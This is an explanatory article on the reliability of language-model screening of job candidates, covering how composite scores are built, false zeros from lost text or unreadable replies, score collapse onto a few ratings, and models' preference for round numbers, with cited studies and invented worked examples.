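# Reliability of language-model screening of job candidates: score collapse, repeated ratings and stratified scoring

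## How a language model scores a job candidate

Employers use large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and write text in reply, to sort job applications. The model reads a resume, an application form or an interview transcript, compares it with the requirements of the job, and returns a judgment, often a number. Much of the research on these systems concerns bias between demographic groups. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that few studies test whether the model picks the better-qualified person. That question concerns how well the model measures candidates, since it can give the same application a different score on a second try or give the same score to candidates who differ.

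### One application, start to finish

Suppose a software developer submits a PDF resume for a job as a backend engineer, someone who builds the server side of an application. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used such a job in an audit of LLM resume screening. The job requires experience with REST APIs (interfaces that programs use to exchange data), the database language SQL and automated testing. Experience with Docker, a tool for packaging software, or Redis, a fast data store, is a plus.

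The software first turns the file into text. HackerRank's *hiring agent*, a resume scorer with public code, converts the PDF to text that keeps headings, links and tables. It then calls the model once for each section of the resume (work, education, skills, projects and so on) and combines the answers into one structured record. *Science-Based Matching* (Moore, 2026), a white paper from the interview-software company HireVue, describes a version with stricter rules. The model copies the qualifications a person states and infers others from what the person did, so someone who led an eight-person engineering team gets credit for leadership. It leaves out anything the evidence does not settle. The step that rates fit uses only the resulting profile, not the resume. This keeps out irrelevant personal details, but any skill missed during extraction cannot count later.

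Screening software does not always rate an application. Greenhouse, a maker of applicant-tracking software, puts resumes with formatting problems in a group called "Needs manual review", along with the applications of people who opted out of AI review. The skills match from Workday, which sells personnel software, can return "Unable to Score".

The system then needs criteria. At Greenhouse, the hiring team chooses and weights them, and is advised to keep to four to six key skills. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes an LLM that draws the skills and their weights from the job description. Users can then change the skills and weights. Ema's *Scoring Criteria* describes a recruiting tool, still in beta, that makes a single LLM call before any applicants are assessed. The call writes exactly five criteria from the recruiter's query, the active filters and roughly the first 4,000 characters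 of the job description, and marks each as primary (a must-have) or secondary (a nice-to-have). For the backend job, the primary criteria could be REST APIs, SQL and testing, and the secondary ones Docker and Redis. A recruiter who words the query differently may get a different set of criteria.

The prompt, the written instruction to the model, contains the criteria, the candidate's text, the rating scale and the answer format. It often also includes rules for the model's behavior. In Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, which covers a tool in the applicant-tracking systems Lever, Jobvite and JazzHR, the prompt has the model act as a recruiter and disregard age, race, gender and disability. Some designs split the work over several prompts. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) proposes an extractor, an evaluator, a summarizer and a score formatter, and lets the evaluator look up outside material such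 as professional certifications and university rankings. HireVue uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build the profiles and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate fit.

The model usually returns a set of sub-ratings, one for each criterion. On Ema's scale, 0 means the profile contains no evidence, 1 means the evidence is speculative, 2 weak, 3 partial and 4 strong, and 5 means the person has shown a skill in more than one setting. The model must return a whole number for every criterion, with a sentence or two of justification.

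The software then combines the sub-ratings into a composite score. Ema takes a weighted average, with a default weight of 0.6 for each primary criterion and 0.4 for each secondary one:

composite score = sum of (weight × sub-rating) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose the developer gets 4 for REST APIs, 3 for SQL, 4 for testing, 2 for Docker and 0 for Redis. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.4. Dividing it by the total weight of 2.6 gives a composite of 2.85 out of 5. One more point on SQL would raise the composite by 0.23.

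Under this formula, a candidate with no SQL and a 5 on everything else gets a composite of 3.85, a full point above the developer who has all three required skills. This contradicts Ema's claim that a candidate who misses a must-have scores low. In a weighted average, high ratings elsewhere can make up for a missing skill, and a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 does little to prevent that. Moore describes a partial solution from HireVue, which averages the ratings for knowledge, skills and abilities, then scales the result by how well the person's experience level and location suit the job, so that a bad mismatch lowers the whole score. A third option is a gate that puts anyone missing a requirement in a lower group, whatever their other ratings are.

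### What the scores decide

An employer can use a composite score as a cutoff or to rank candidates. Candidates who score below a cutoff do not go forward, a rule that Roy and colleagues write as "shortlist if score ≥ *t*". A ranking orders candidates without removing any. Products mix the two; HiringThing, another recruiting system, uses thresholds for each job to sort applicants into strong, moderate and weak matches.

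Workday's HiredScore uses a gate. Workday (2026) announced an opt-in version in August 2026 in which an LLM checks each qualification separately against the resume. Candidates who meet all the basic qualifications get an A or a B, and the others get a C or a D. The choice within each pair depends on the preferred qualifications and the scores on the basic ones. The applicant without SQL, who scored higher under the weighted average, would get a C at best.

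Greenhouse's Talent Matching, which runs on OpenAI's technology, places each applicant in one of four match categories (strong, good, partial or limited) or sets the application aside for manual review. The recruiter's list is sorted by category and then by application date, so differences in how well two applicants in the same category match the job don't affect their order.

HireVue's matching score determines which openings a job seeker sees on an employer's career site. The employer never sees the score, and it does not screen anyone out.

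People still make the formal decision in many of these systems. Greenhouse states that Talent Matching never advances or rejects anyone by itself, and recruiters can override a category they think is wrong. But a recruiter with several hundred applications has to choose which to read first. Roy and colleagues observe that a screening system can influence which applications get attention, and how candidates look on paper, even where recruiters make the final decision. Greenhouse also lets users filter the list and reject many candidates at once. How much a reviewer corrects therefore depends on how many low-scored applications they open.

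### Six decision interfaces

Roy and colleagues use the term "decision interface" for the form of judgment that the employer requests from the model. They compare six.

- Pass or fail. Employ's Talent Fit returns a yes-or-no decision on fit, with an explanation of the candidate's strengths and of points to clarify. The judgment is holistic, with no formula behind it.
- A grade, meaning one of a few ordered categories. HiredScore's A to D is an example; Roy and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5.
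- A score from 0 to 100. The one in greytHR's *How are candidates scored using the AI-based profile scoring?* rests on the fit of a candidate's skills, experience, qualifications and location.
- A checklist. The tool in Hireology's *AI Match*, also in beta, marks up to ten attributes as Found, Missing or Unclear and puts the candidates with the most matches at the top.
- A pair. The model sees two resumes for the same job and names the stronger one or declares a tie. Roy and colleagues presented each pair in both orders.
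- A ranking of several candidates at once. The prompt in *ConFit v3* (2026), a research system for matching resumes to jobs, has the model summarize the job, assess each resume, compare them, and then list them from best to worst fit.

These forms leave different amounts of the decision to the employer. With pass or fail, the model weighs the evidence and applies a cutoff in one step. With a 0–100 score, the employer chooses the cutoff. With a checklist, the employer decides how to combine the items and can check each one against the resume.

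They also differ in whether a candidate's result depends on the other applicants. Employ evaluates each applicant separately, so a job may end up with forty matches or none. In a pair or a ranking, the same resume can win or lose depending on which resumes it is compared with. Comparing every pair also takes many prompts, since 200 applicants form 19,900 pairs, and each pair needs two prompts if it is to appear in both orders. Among the forms that return one overall verdict per resume, Roy and colleagues found that the 0–100 score responded most to large changes in qualifications. The results of both kinds of comparison changed with the order of the resumes.

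### The score as a measurement

Give a model the same resume and the same prompt many times, and the scores will often scatter around some average. Call that average the stable score. Any single score then has two parts:

observed score = stable score + error

The recruiter normally sees only the total score. Ema's scorer, for instance, skips candidates who already have a composite score unless something triggers a new run, so the list shows each person's score from a single run and doesn't show how much another run's score might differ.

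Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from the stable part of each score. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of variation.

reliability = variance of stable scores ÷ variance of observed scores

If the errors are unrelated to the stable scores, the variance of the observed scores equals the variance of the stable scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability then lies between 0 (all noise) and 1 (no noise). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a reliability of 0.7 to mean that 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. It treats values above 0.7 as acceptable, following a convention in psychological testing. Test makers usually want 0.9 or more when people will use a score to make a decision about an individual.

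A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is fitness for the job. A reliable score is not necessarily valid, because a model may consistently give resumes higher scores for being long.

In an invented example, five candidates apply to an employer that can offer two interviews. From strongest to weakest, they are Asha, Bruno, Carla, Dmitri and Elin. Four screens each score every candidate twice. The constant screen always returns 70. The bunched screen ranks the candidates correctly on average, but its stable scores are only two points apart, running from 74 for Asha to 66 for Elin. The spread screen has stable scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. The length screen has the same spread but scores longer resumes higher, and the weaker candidates happen to have written longer ones. In every screen except the constant one, each run adds or subtracts 4 points at random.

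| Candidate | Constant | Bunched | Spread | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 70, 70 | 70, 78 | 86, 94 | 46, 54 |
| Bruno | 70, 70 | 76, 68 | 84, 76 | 64, 56 |
| Carla | 70, 70 | 66, 74 | 66, 74 | 66, 74 |
| Dmitri | 70, 70 | 72, 64 | 64, 56 | 84, 76 |
| Elin | 70, 70 | 70, 62 | 54, 46 | 94, 86 |
| Reliability | undefined | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The constant screen gives all five people the same score on every run, so the employer can't use it to choose between them. A cutoff of 70 passes everyone and a cutoff of 71 passes no one, so the employer has to fill the two interviews some other way, perhaps by date of application. A vendor could still truthfully report that 100% of its scores were the same on a second run. The reliability formula, however, gives no result, because both variances are zero and zero divided by zero is undefined.

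With the bunched screen, the first run sends Bruno and Dmitri to interview and the second sends Asha and Carla. The spread screen has errors of the same size, but it picks Asha and Bruno both times and keeps all five candidates in the right order. Four points of noise matters much more when candidates are two points apart than when they are ten apart. The error variance is 16 in both screens, but the variance of the stable scores is 8 in the bunched screen and 200 in the spread one, so the reliabilities are 8/24 and 200/216.

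A reliability figure therefore depends on both the model and the pool of candidates. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the yes-or-no items of a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short answers to science questions against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of the items wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the model's marks and 0.5231 on error-free marks. Zhu then ran simulations that kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A vendor that tests its screen on a mix of veterans and novices can therefore expect a higher figure than an employer whose applicants all meet the basic requirements.

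The length screen has a reliability of 0.93 and sends the two weakest candidates to interview every time. Rerunning it would never expose the problem, but changing the resume would. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a two-part test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant facts alone, such as new formatting, and should change when an edit alters those facts. They compare a judge that passes only the first part to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, and the constant screen is such a judge.

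Chen and colleagues ran the two-sided test on seven LLM judges, which assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges held steady under at least 90% of the harmless edits, they kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when it should have stayed the same, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when it should have changed. These figures do not carry over to hiring, because the judges assessed scientific claims rather than resumes. The test itself still applies, since deleting the SQL experience from the developer's resume should lower the score and changing the font should not.

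Passing such a test would not show whether high scorers do the job well. Moore reports that HireVue's preliminary validation, which used 200 synthetic candidates and 15 jobs, found a correlation of 0.79 between the system's ratings and a benchmark calibrated by experts. This is evidence that the model and the experts judge candidates similarly, but it cannot show that either predicts job performance correctly, because synthetic candidates have no job performance to measure.

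## Scores of zero and where they come from

Screening software can give a candidate a 0, or a score close to it, because the person is unqualified. It can also do so because a skill isn't on the resume, text went missing before it reached the model, a program couldn't read the model's reply, or a formula multiplies the sub-ratings and one of them is low. A recruiter who sees a 0 will probably conclude that the person is unqualified, but the 0 is false if the candidate has the qualification.

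### A failed requirement

Some zeros are intended, because the employer has set a requirement, such as a nursing license or the right to work in the country, and anyone who doesn't meet it is rejected with a score of zero. This works only if the software can tell whether an answer meets the requirement.

*Humanless Resources?*, an investigation by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, describes how the group's staff applied for test jobs in early 2026 on Talenteria, a recruitment platform with AI scoring. Employers there can mark a question as a "knockout", so that an unsatisfactory answer immediately disqualifies the candidate. One question asked which coding languages the candidate knew, and the expected answer was "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript". The test candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, plus AI tools such as Claude Code. The answer got 1 star out of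 4 and the label "No match". The platform's explanation was that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages not on the list.

JS is JavaScript, so the answer covered three of the five languages. That should pass if the employer wanted any of the five but not if it wanted all of them, and the list doesn't make clear which. Either way, the candidate shouldn't lose points for knowing extra languages. Privacy International argues that most assessors would consider someone strong in C++ and Rust over-qualified for a job in Java or C#. Some employers would disagree, since a team that needs Java next week may not want to wait for a new hire to learn it.

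Talenteria (2026) replied that knockout questions are for strict, objective requirements such as work authorization or a license, and that few customers use them. By that standard the test used the wrong kind of question, though the free trial's setup page had no warning against this. The company has also moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to GPT-5 models since the test. The result therefore shows one way a requirement check can fail, but not how often this happens or whether the current product fails the same way.

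Candidates give loose answers even to yes-or-no questions when they type into a text box. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) reports that testers answered "n/a" to a question about non-compete agreements, where the expected answer was "No", and "Potentially" to one about willingness to travel, where the expected answer was "Yes". A person would accept the first and ask a follow-up about the second. To check whether the model rejects acceptable answers because of their wording, an employer can submit several wordings of a passing answer and read the stated reason for each rejection.

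The rejection step needs its own check. The testers set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, but it moved only two of the applications that scored 2.83 to the reject folder and left the others where they were.

### A skill that isn't on the resume

A candidate who answers "No" when asked about SQL has given negative evidence, while one who leaves SQL off a resume has given no direct evidence either way. Both score 0 on a scale like Ema's, where 0 means "no evidence".

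Omitting a skill is stronger evidence that an applicant lacks it when most people with the skill list it. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants know SQL and 54 of those list it. The 46 who don't list it are the 40 who don't know SQL and 6 who do. Only about 13% of them know it, so a low rating is a reasonable guess for an applicant who doesn't list SQL.

Scoring a candidate 0 because a keyword is missing is especially unreliable for soft skills such as teamwork. *Detecting Soft Skills in ML Engineering Roles CVs* (2026) found 1,354 cases of a CV showing a particular soft skill. The skill was explicit in 347 cases and implied by descriptions of the person's work in the other 1,007, so a keyword search would have missed 74.4% of the total. If 60 of 100 CVs show a skill and a search misses 74.4% of them, a CV without a keyword match still has a 53% chance of showing it, so a 0 based on that search adds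 very little to the 60% base rate. The 74.4% figure depends on how accurately the study's LLM read the descriptions, and a screen that uses an LLM should miss fewer of these cases than a keyword search.

Some open-source screeners are written to score missing evidence as 0. The documentation page *github verification* describes a function that scores a candidate's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The function starts everyone at 40 points, then sets the score to 0 if there is no GitHub link. A developer who has no link because their employer owns all their code gets a 0, even though no one has judged that code.

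HackerRank's *hiring agent* has a milder version of this problem. Kinsky (2026) points out in *HackerRank open sourced its ATS* that the agent gives 35 of its 100 basic points for open-source contributions and 30 for personal projects, so engineers whose best work never appeared on GitHub can lose more than half the total. Resume format can matter too, since the rubric in *AI Hiring with LLMs* reserves one point in ten for a "self-evaluation", which many applicants may not think to write.

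A system can also penalize candidates for lacking something the job never required. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial matching system that guards against this. A separate component reads only the job description and decides whether the job requires a certification. If not, the system leaves certification out of the results.

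The justification beside a 0 is the best place to start looking for these errors. "No mention of SQL" and "states no SQL experience" call for different responses. Another check is to add one truthful line about the skill and run the screen again. If the rating rises, the omission caused the 0. If it doesn't, the cause is less clear, because models can overlook information they are given. In one example from Castleman and colleagues, almost all the models ignored an added educational credential.

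### Text that never reaches the model

Sometimes the candidate listed the skill but the software lost it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who built the resume parser in Alibaba's HR platform, found in *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* that about 20% of resumes have layouts, such as multiple columns, that break the normal reading order. A program that reads straight across two columns can insert a list of skills into the middle of a job description. Unusual fonts and encodings also cause errors, and the software misses text inside images unless it runs character recognition on them.

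The system that Chekin and colleagues describe reads only the first 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document. About 94% of resumes fit within that limit. In the other 6%, anything past the limit can't count for the candidate.

Garbled text can change a screening result even when the candidate's qualifications stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote resumes for 102 invented candidates, then added simulated extraction errors. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed its verdict on which of two candidates was better, or whether they tied, in 47.2% of comparisons. That model was not clearly better than keyword matching at picking the stronger candidate, so a better model might change fewer verdicts. The 47.2% also doesn't show how often garbled text leads to a score of zero, because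 it counts changed verdicts.

These faults are fairly easy to find, because the hiring company can compare the original file with the extracted text. If a three-page PDF yields forty words, or the extracted text lacks the candidate's current employer, the extraction has failed. The company should set such files aside, as Chekin and colleagues did with two corrupted or nearly empty resumes they found while checking the stability of their labels.

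### Refusals and unreadable replies

The model may also read the whole resume and judge it well but reply in a form the software can't use. *Application of LLM Agents in Recruitment* (2024) asked several models to grade 838 resumes out of 100. Meta's LLaMA2 models sometimes answered with a letter grade such as "A" or "B+++". The researchers recorded every grade that wasn't a two-digit number as a 0, so a resume graded "A" received the lowest possible score.

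| Model | Grades recorded as 0 | Share of 838 resumes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 190 | 22.7% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 22 | 2.6% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 8 | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

Further training on resume grading cut the errors to one for the 7B model and none for the 13B. The LLaMA2 models date from 2023, and newer ones follow format instructions much better, but the problem hasn't gone away. *EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on recruitment tasks in Chinese. One task asked for a verdict on a candidate's fit, with an explanation, in JSON, a format that programs can parse. Eleven models produced valid JSON at least 97.8% of the time, but MiniMax-M3 did so in only 298 of 872 replies. Unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, so its accuracy was 27.18%. A plain text search found exactly one verdict in each of the 872 replies, and 70.07% of those verdicts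 were correct.

Those zeros counted against the model, not the candidates. But a screening product with the same parser would have had no usable verdict for about two thirds of its applicants, and would have had to record something for them anyway. In a separate yes-or-no task, Yang and colleagues counted any invalid answer as "not fit". An employer that adopted this rule could reject an applicant because the model's output was missing a bracket.

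According to its documentation page, *interview grading*, the interview grader from the same project as the GitHub scorer raises any negative score to 0, partly to catch parsing errors. If the model added a stray hyphen that turned 85 into −85, the candidate would get a 0. The program then compares the interview score with the GitHub score. If the two differ by more than 30 points and the candidate gave a GitHub link, it reports "FRAUD DETECTED" and starts an integrity check that can lead to a penalty. A stray hyphen could therefore put an honest candidate under suspicion of fraud. The same code has a fallback score of 50, which is harder to notice than a 0 because it looks like an ordinary mediocre result.

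*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, records verdicts, refusals and malformed replies as three separate outcomes, and keeps the raw text of a malformed reply instead of rounding it to the nearest label. It also warns that models phrase refusals differently, so a filter that recognizes only one company's wording will miss refusals from the others. An employer can check old data by plotting the scores. A cluster at exactly 0, with no other scores below 55, suggests a software fault.

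### Multiplied sub-ratings

When a formula multiplies sub-ratings, one low value can bring the composite score close to 0. For example, a candidate rated 0.9 on three criteria and 0.1 on a fourth, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an average of 0.70 but a product of 0.07. If the 0.1 were a 0, the average would fall only to 0.675, but the product would be 0.

Multiplying sub-ratings can produce a tiny composite even when none of them is weak. For example, ten ratings of 0.7 multiply to 0.028. Taking the tenth root brings that back to 0.7, but a single rating of 0 still makes the composite 0, whatever the other ratings are.

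Multiplying sub-ratings is reasonable when every factor is indispensable, as with a license and the right to work. It is risky when any of the zeros could be false. A weighted sum limits the effect of a false zero. In the task where MiniMax-M3 did badly, the verdict made up half the composite, so a candidate with a verdict of 0 could still score up to 50 points. Recomputing the composite from the stored sub-ratings can reveal the problem. If the sub-ratings are mostly high and the composite is near 0, the formula caused the low score.

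### One false zero among four sub-ratings

Suppose Asha, Bruno, Carla and Dmitri apply for the backend job, and the screen rates each of them from 0 to 5 on four equally weighted criteria. Asha listed SQL in a sidebar that the PDF converter dropped, so the screen gives her a false zero for it. The table shows her ratings as they should be, then with the false zero, then with SQL marked "unknown" and left out of the average.

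| Candidate | REST APIs | SQL | Testing | Docker | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha, correct | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Bruno | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Dmitri | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Asha, SQL scored 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Asha, SQL unknown | 4 | unknown | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The false zero moves Asha from first place to last. It lowers her score by 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 points, more than the 1 point that separates the best candidate from the worst. If SQL were a strict requirement, the zero would disqualify her.

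With SQL marked "unknown", she ranks first again at 4.00. But that score is the average of her other three ratings, so it is a guess that assumes her SQL is as good as her other skills. A candidate with the same three ratings who can't write SQL, and leaves it off the resume, would also get 4.00. If the screen always filled gaps this way, applicants would have a reason to leave out their weak skills.

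A range is more accurate. Asha's SQL rating could be anything from 0 to 5, so her composite lies between 3.00 and 4.25, which could rank her anywhere from last to first. The screen can't rank her until someone opens the PDF or asks her about SQL.

### Scales with an unused bottom

Apart from the count of unreadable grades in the LLaMA2 experiment, no published study appears to measure how often resume or interview screens give zeros, or how many of those zeros are false. In *Towards Smarter Hiring* (Maity, Deroy and Sarkar, 2025), nine older models and three HR managers scored 3,890 transcripts of mock interview answers from 0 to 5 on six criteria, but the paper reports average scores, which can't show how many zeros there were.

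Their averages do show that a model can fail in the opposite direction, by scoring too high. The managers' averages on the six criteria ran from 2.16 to 3.35, while those of text-ada-001, a small early OpenAI model, ran from 3.84 to 4.25. GPT-4 Turbo's averages were much closer to the managers', at 1.98 to 3.38. *Application of LLM Agents in Recruitment* found that GPT-4 tended to give resumes grades between 85 and 90. In one audit of interview scoring, the model never gave the verdict "No Hire".

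When a system typically gives candidates grades of 80 or 90, a low cutoff screens no one out. A 0 among those grades is more likely to come from a software fault than from the candidate's resume.

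## Why most candidates receive the same few scores

Score collapse is the use of only a few values of a rating scale for candidates who differ. Unlike a false zero, which misplaces one candidate, it affects the whole list, because the recruiter can't tell apart the people in the largest group with the same score. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), an audit of interview scoring posted in July, has the most detailed figures.

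### Nine models, five ratings

The audit used ten behavioral interview questions, which ask people how they handle situations such as a failure or a conflict with a teammate. Each question came with a sample answer from a popular GitHub collection with more than 8,000 stars. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon hiring a mid-level or senior software engineer. The prompt asked for about 200 words of feedback, followed by one of five ratings.

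There are 540 possible combinations of question, company, level and model. To save money, the audit covered 141 of them, with 10 to 50 repeats of each, and produced 4,600 ratings.

| Rating | Share of ratings (p) | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|
| No Hire | 0.0% | 0 |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% | 0.2753 |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% | 0.1998 |
| Hire | 8.4% | 0.2081 |
| Strong Hire | 0.43% | 0.0234 |
| Entropy | | 0.707 |

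The last column gives the entropy, a measure of how evenly the ratings are spread over the scale. It is the sum of −p ln p over the five categories, where p is each category's share of the ratings, and is measured in nats. The entropy is 0 if every rating is the same and reaches its maximum of ln 5 = 1.609 if all five ratings are equally common. The models' ratings have an entropy of 0.707 nats, or 44% of the maximum.

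The exponential of the entropy in nats gives an effective number of categories, which is easier to picture. Five equally common ratings give e^1.609 = 5, and one rating given to everyone gives e^0 = 1. The audit's ratings give e^0.707 = 2.03, so the five-point scale carried about as much information as a two-point scale with both points used equally often.

That comparison makes the models look slightly better than they were, because they didn't split their ratings evenly. Two ratings drawn at random from the 4,600 would match 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the ratings were split evenly between two scores and 20% if they were split evenly among five.

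Suppose 200 applicants received ratings in these proportions and the employer could interview 40. A cutoff at "Hire" would pass about 18 people, and a cutoff at "Leaning Hire" would pass 172. To fill the other 22 interviews, the recruiter would have to choose among 154 people who were all rated "Leaning Hire".

### How much of the narrow range is an error?

The audit can't show why most candidates receive the same few scores, because its answers may all have been about equally good. It used one answer for each of ten questions, all from a collection that people use as a model for their own interviews. An accurate judge would give equally good answers about the same rating. The 0.0% for "No Hire" is especially weak evidence, because no answer in the set clearly deserved that rating. The paper lists the single answer per question among its limitations, yet it also concludes that the models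 have "no mechanism to flag clearly unqualified candidates". Testing that would require adding deliberately bad answers, such as one that blames a colleague for everything or never addresses the question, to see whether the models use the bottom of the scale.

The answers did get somewhat different ratings. On a scale where "No Hire" is 1 and "Strong Hire" is 5, the flagship models' averages ran from 2.18 for "Tell me about yourself" to 3.23 for a question about not knowing the answer. But each question had its own answer, so we can't tell whether the models treated the questions differently or judged some answers to be better.

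The pooled shares also depend on which models the audit sampled most. Five of the nine models, mostly cheaper ones, got 50 repeats per cell, and the other four got 10. Where all nine rated the same question, those five supplied 250 of every 290 ratings. The flagship models were stricter, with an average of 2.67 against 2.98 for the lightweight ones. Giving each model equal weight would therefore probably move some ratings from "Leaning Hire" to "Leaning No Hire" and raise the effective number of categories somewhat. (The audit also measured how often a model repeated its own rating and how far the models agreed with one another, which are separate questions.)

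### Other cases of near-identical scores

Three other experiments produced lists of nearly equal scores, and in each of them the candidates were unusual.

In *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model interviewed ten candidates for a team, one at a time, and rated each from 1 to 10. All ten got a 9 or a 9.5, although the researchers describe the answers as visibly different in quality. The candidates were ten versions of the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, each with different further training, and the interviewer was another version of it. The interviewer may have been too weak to notice the errors in the answers. It also wrote the questions, which were supposed to contain traps such as a false premise.

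*You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025) tested a personality questionnaire for software engineers, made up of 216 statements rated from 1 to 9. Nine models acted as HR experts and each judged nine completed questionnaires, eight filled in by language models and one containing the company's preferred answers. They could choose "Strongly Recommend", "Recommend with Reservations" or "Not Recommended". In 81 evaluations, no model chose "Not Recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat chose "Strongly Recommend" for all nine questionnaires.

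The top rating was arguably right for the company's own answers. The other eight questionnaires typically differed from those answers by 1.6 to 2.8 points per statement, so a careful judge might have marked some of them down. But the models that filled them in were told to look like ideal team members and to aim for a strong recommendation, and their answers were very similar. When Fu and Shi gave GPT-5-chat less polished questionnaires from two human volunteers, it recommended both "with reservations", so it could use the lower rating.

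The third case, *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024), is older and used GPT-3.5. In June 2023, Lippens sent ChatGPT 34,560 pairs of a vacancy and a CV and asked how likely it was to invite the candidate, from 1 to 100. The score was 70 in 42.26% of cases and 50 in another 25.18%. The study was about ethnic and gender bias, so each vacancy had 18 CVs that differed only in the candidate's name, and a fair judge should give all 18 the same score. Lippens also wrote the CVs to suit the vacancies, so there was little reason for large differences even across jobs.

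The similarity of the CVs can't explain why the scores clustered at 50 and 70 rather than at 58 or 73. With such clusters, a small change in the cutoff can greatly change how many candidates pass. Raising it from 70 to 71 would have removed 42% of all candidates. With a cutoff of 50, ChatGPT would have invited 96.88% of the candidates, far more than the roughly 20% that human recruiters invite in comparable experiments.

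### Printing only the likeliest score

One proposed cause lies in the last step of scoring, when the model turns its judgment into a number. Before an LLM writes a token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. With greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token and discards the rest.

Suppose a model rates Asha and Dmitri from 1 to 5. Just before it writes each score, it assigns the following probabilities to the possible scores (the numbers are invented).

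| Score | Asha | Dmitri |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 38% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |
| Printed score | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.56 | 2.50 |

The recruiter sees a 3 for both Asha and Dmitri. But the model's second most likely score was 4 for Asha and 2 for Dmitri. If each candidate's score is instead an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, the two are more than a point apart.

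The printed number can even put people in the wrong order. If Bruno's probabilities are 2% for a 2, 48% for a 3 and 50% for a 4, he gets a printed 4 and ranks above Asha, although his average of 3.48 is lower than hers.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often this matters, using pairs of chatbot responses in which people had marked one as better. On a nine-point scale, the most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In those tied pairs, comparing the averages of the score distributions identified the better response with 72% accuracy for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, where guessing would give 50%. So the distributions often contained a difference that the printed score left out.

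A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties. With 99 points instead of nine, Llama's ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%. An employer that switches from a ten-point scale to a hundred-point one may therefore get just as many ties.

Asking for an explanation before the score makes the hidden differences smaller. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation first, the typical spread of its probabilities on the nine-point scale shrank from about 0.8 points to 0.3. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the explanation follows one line of reasoning, and the score then follows from it. In the interview audit, the model gave feedback before the rating and ran at the least random setting available, so both effects could have been present. The audit recorded only the final ratings, so nobody can check how close in probability the second most likely rating was to the first. Employers who want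 explanations, for instance to answer a rejected candidate, may lose some of the score's detail.

### A preference for certain numbers

The 50s and 70s in Lippens's study suggest that models favor some numbers regardless of what they are judging. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the ends of the scale. GPT-5-mini scored the same 2,284 responses to math, science, coding and writing tasks on scales such as 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and 6.2 to 7.2.

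On the scale from 0 to 5, the model gave the top score to 78.9% of the responses. The top score should have been about as common on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but the model gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 is 80% of the way up that scale, so the model's tendency to give round numbers lowered many responses' scores by 20 percentage points.

Comparing two scales of equal width makes the cause fairly clear. One runs from 6.0 to 7.0 and the other from 6.2 to 7.2, so only the first has a round number at the top. After conversion to the 0–100 scale, an average of 16.0% of scores from the first scale were more than ten points away from the score the same response received on the 0–100 scale, compared with 81.5% from the second.

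The experiment matters for hiring even though employers are unlikely to use a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. Models also overuse certain numbers on ordinary scales, where the effect is harder to see. If a model tends to write 85 whenever its judgment falls between 81 and 89, no single score looks odd. Changing the scale also had more effect on open-ended tasks than on tasks with a right answer, and judging a resume is closer to an open-ended task. The effect was generally smaller in stronger models, but it did not disappear.

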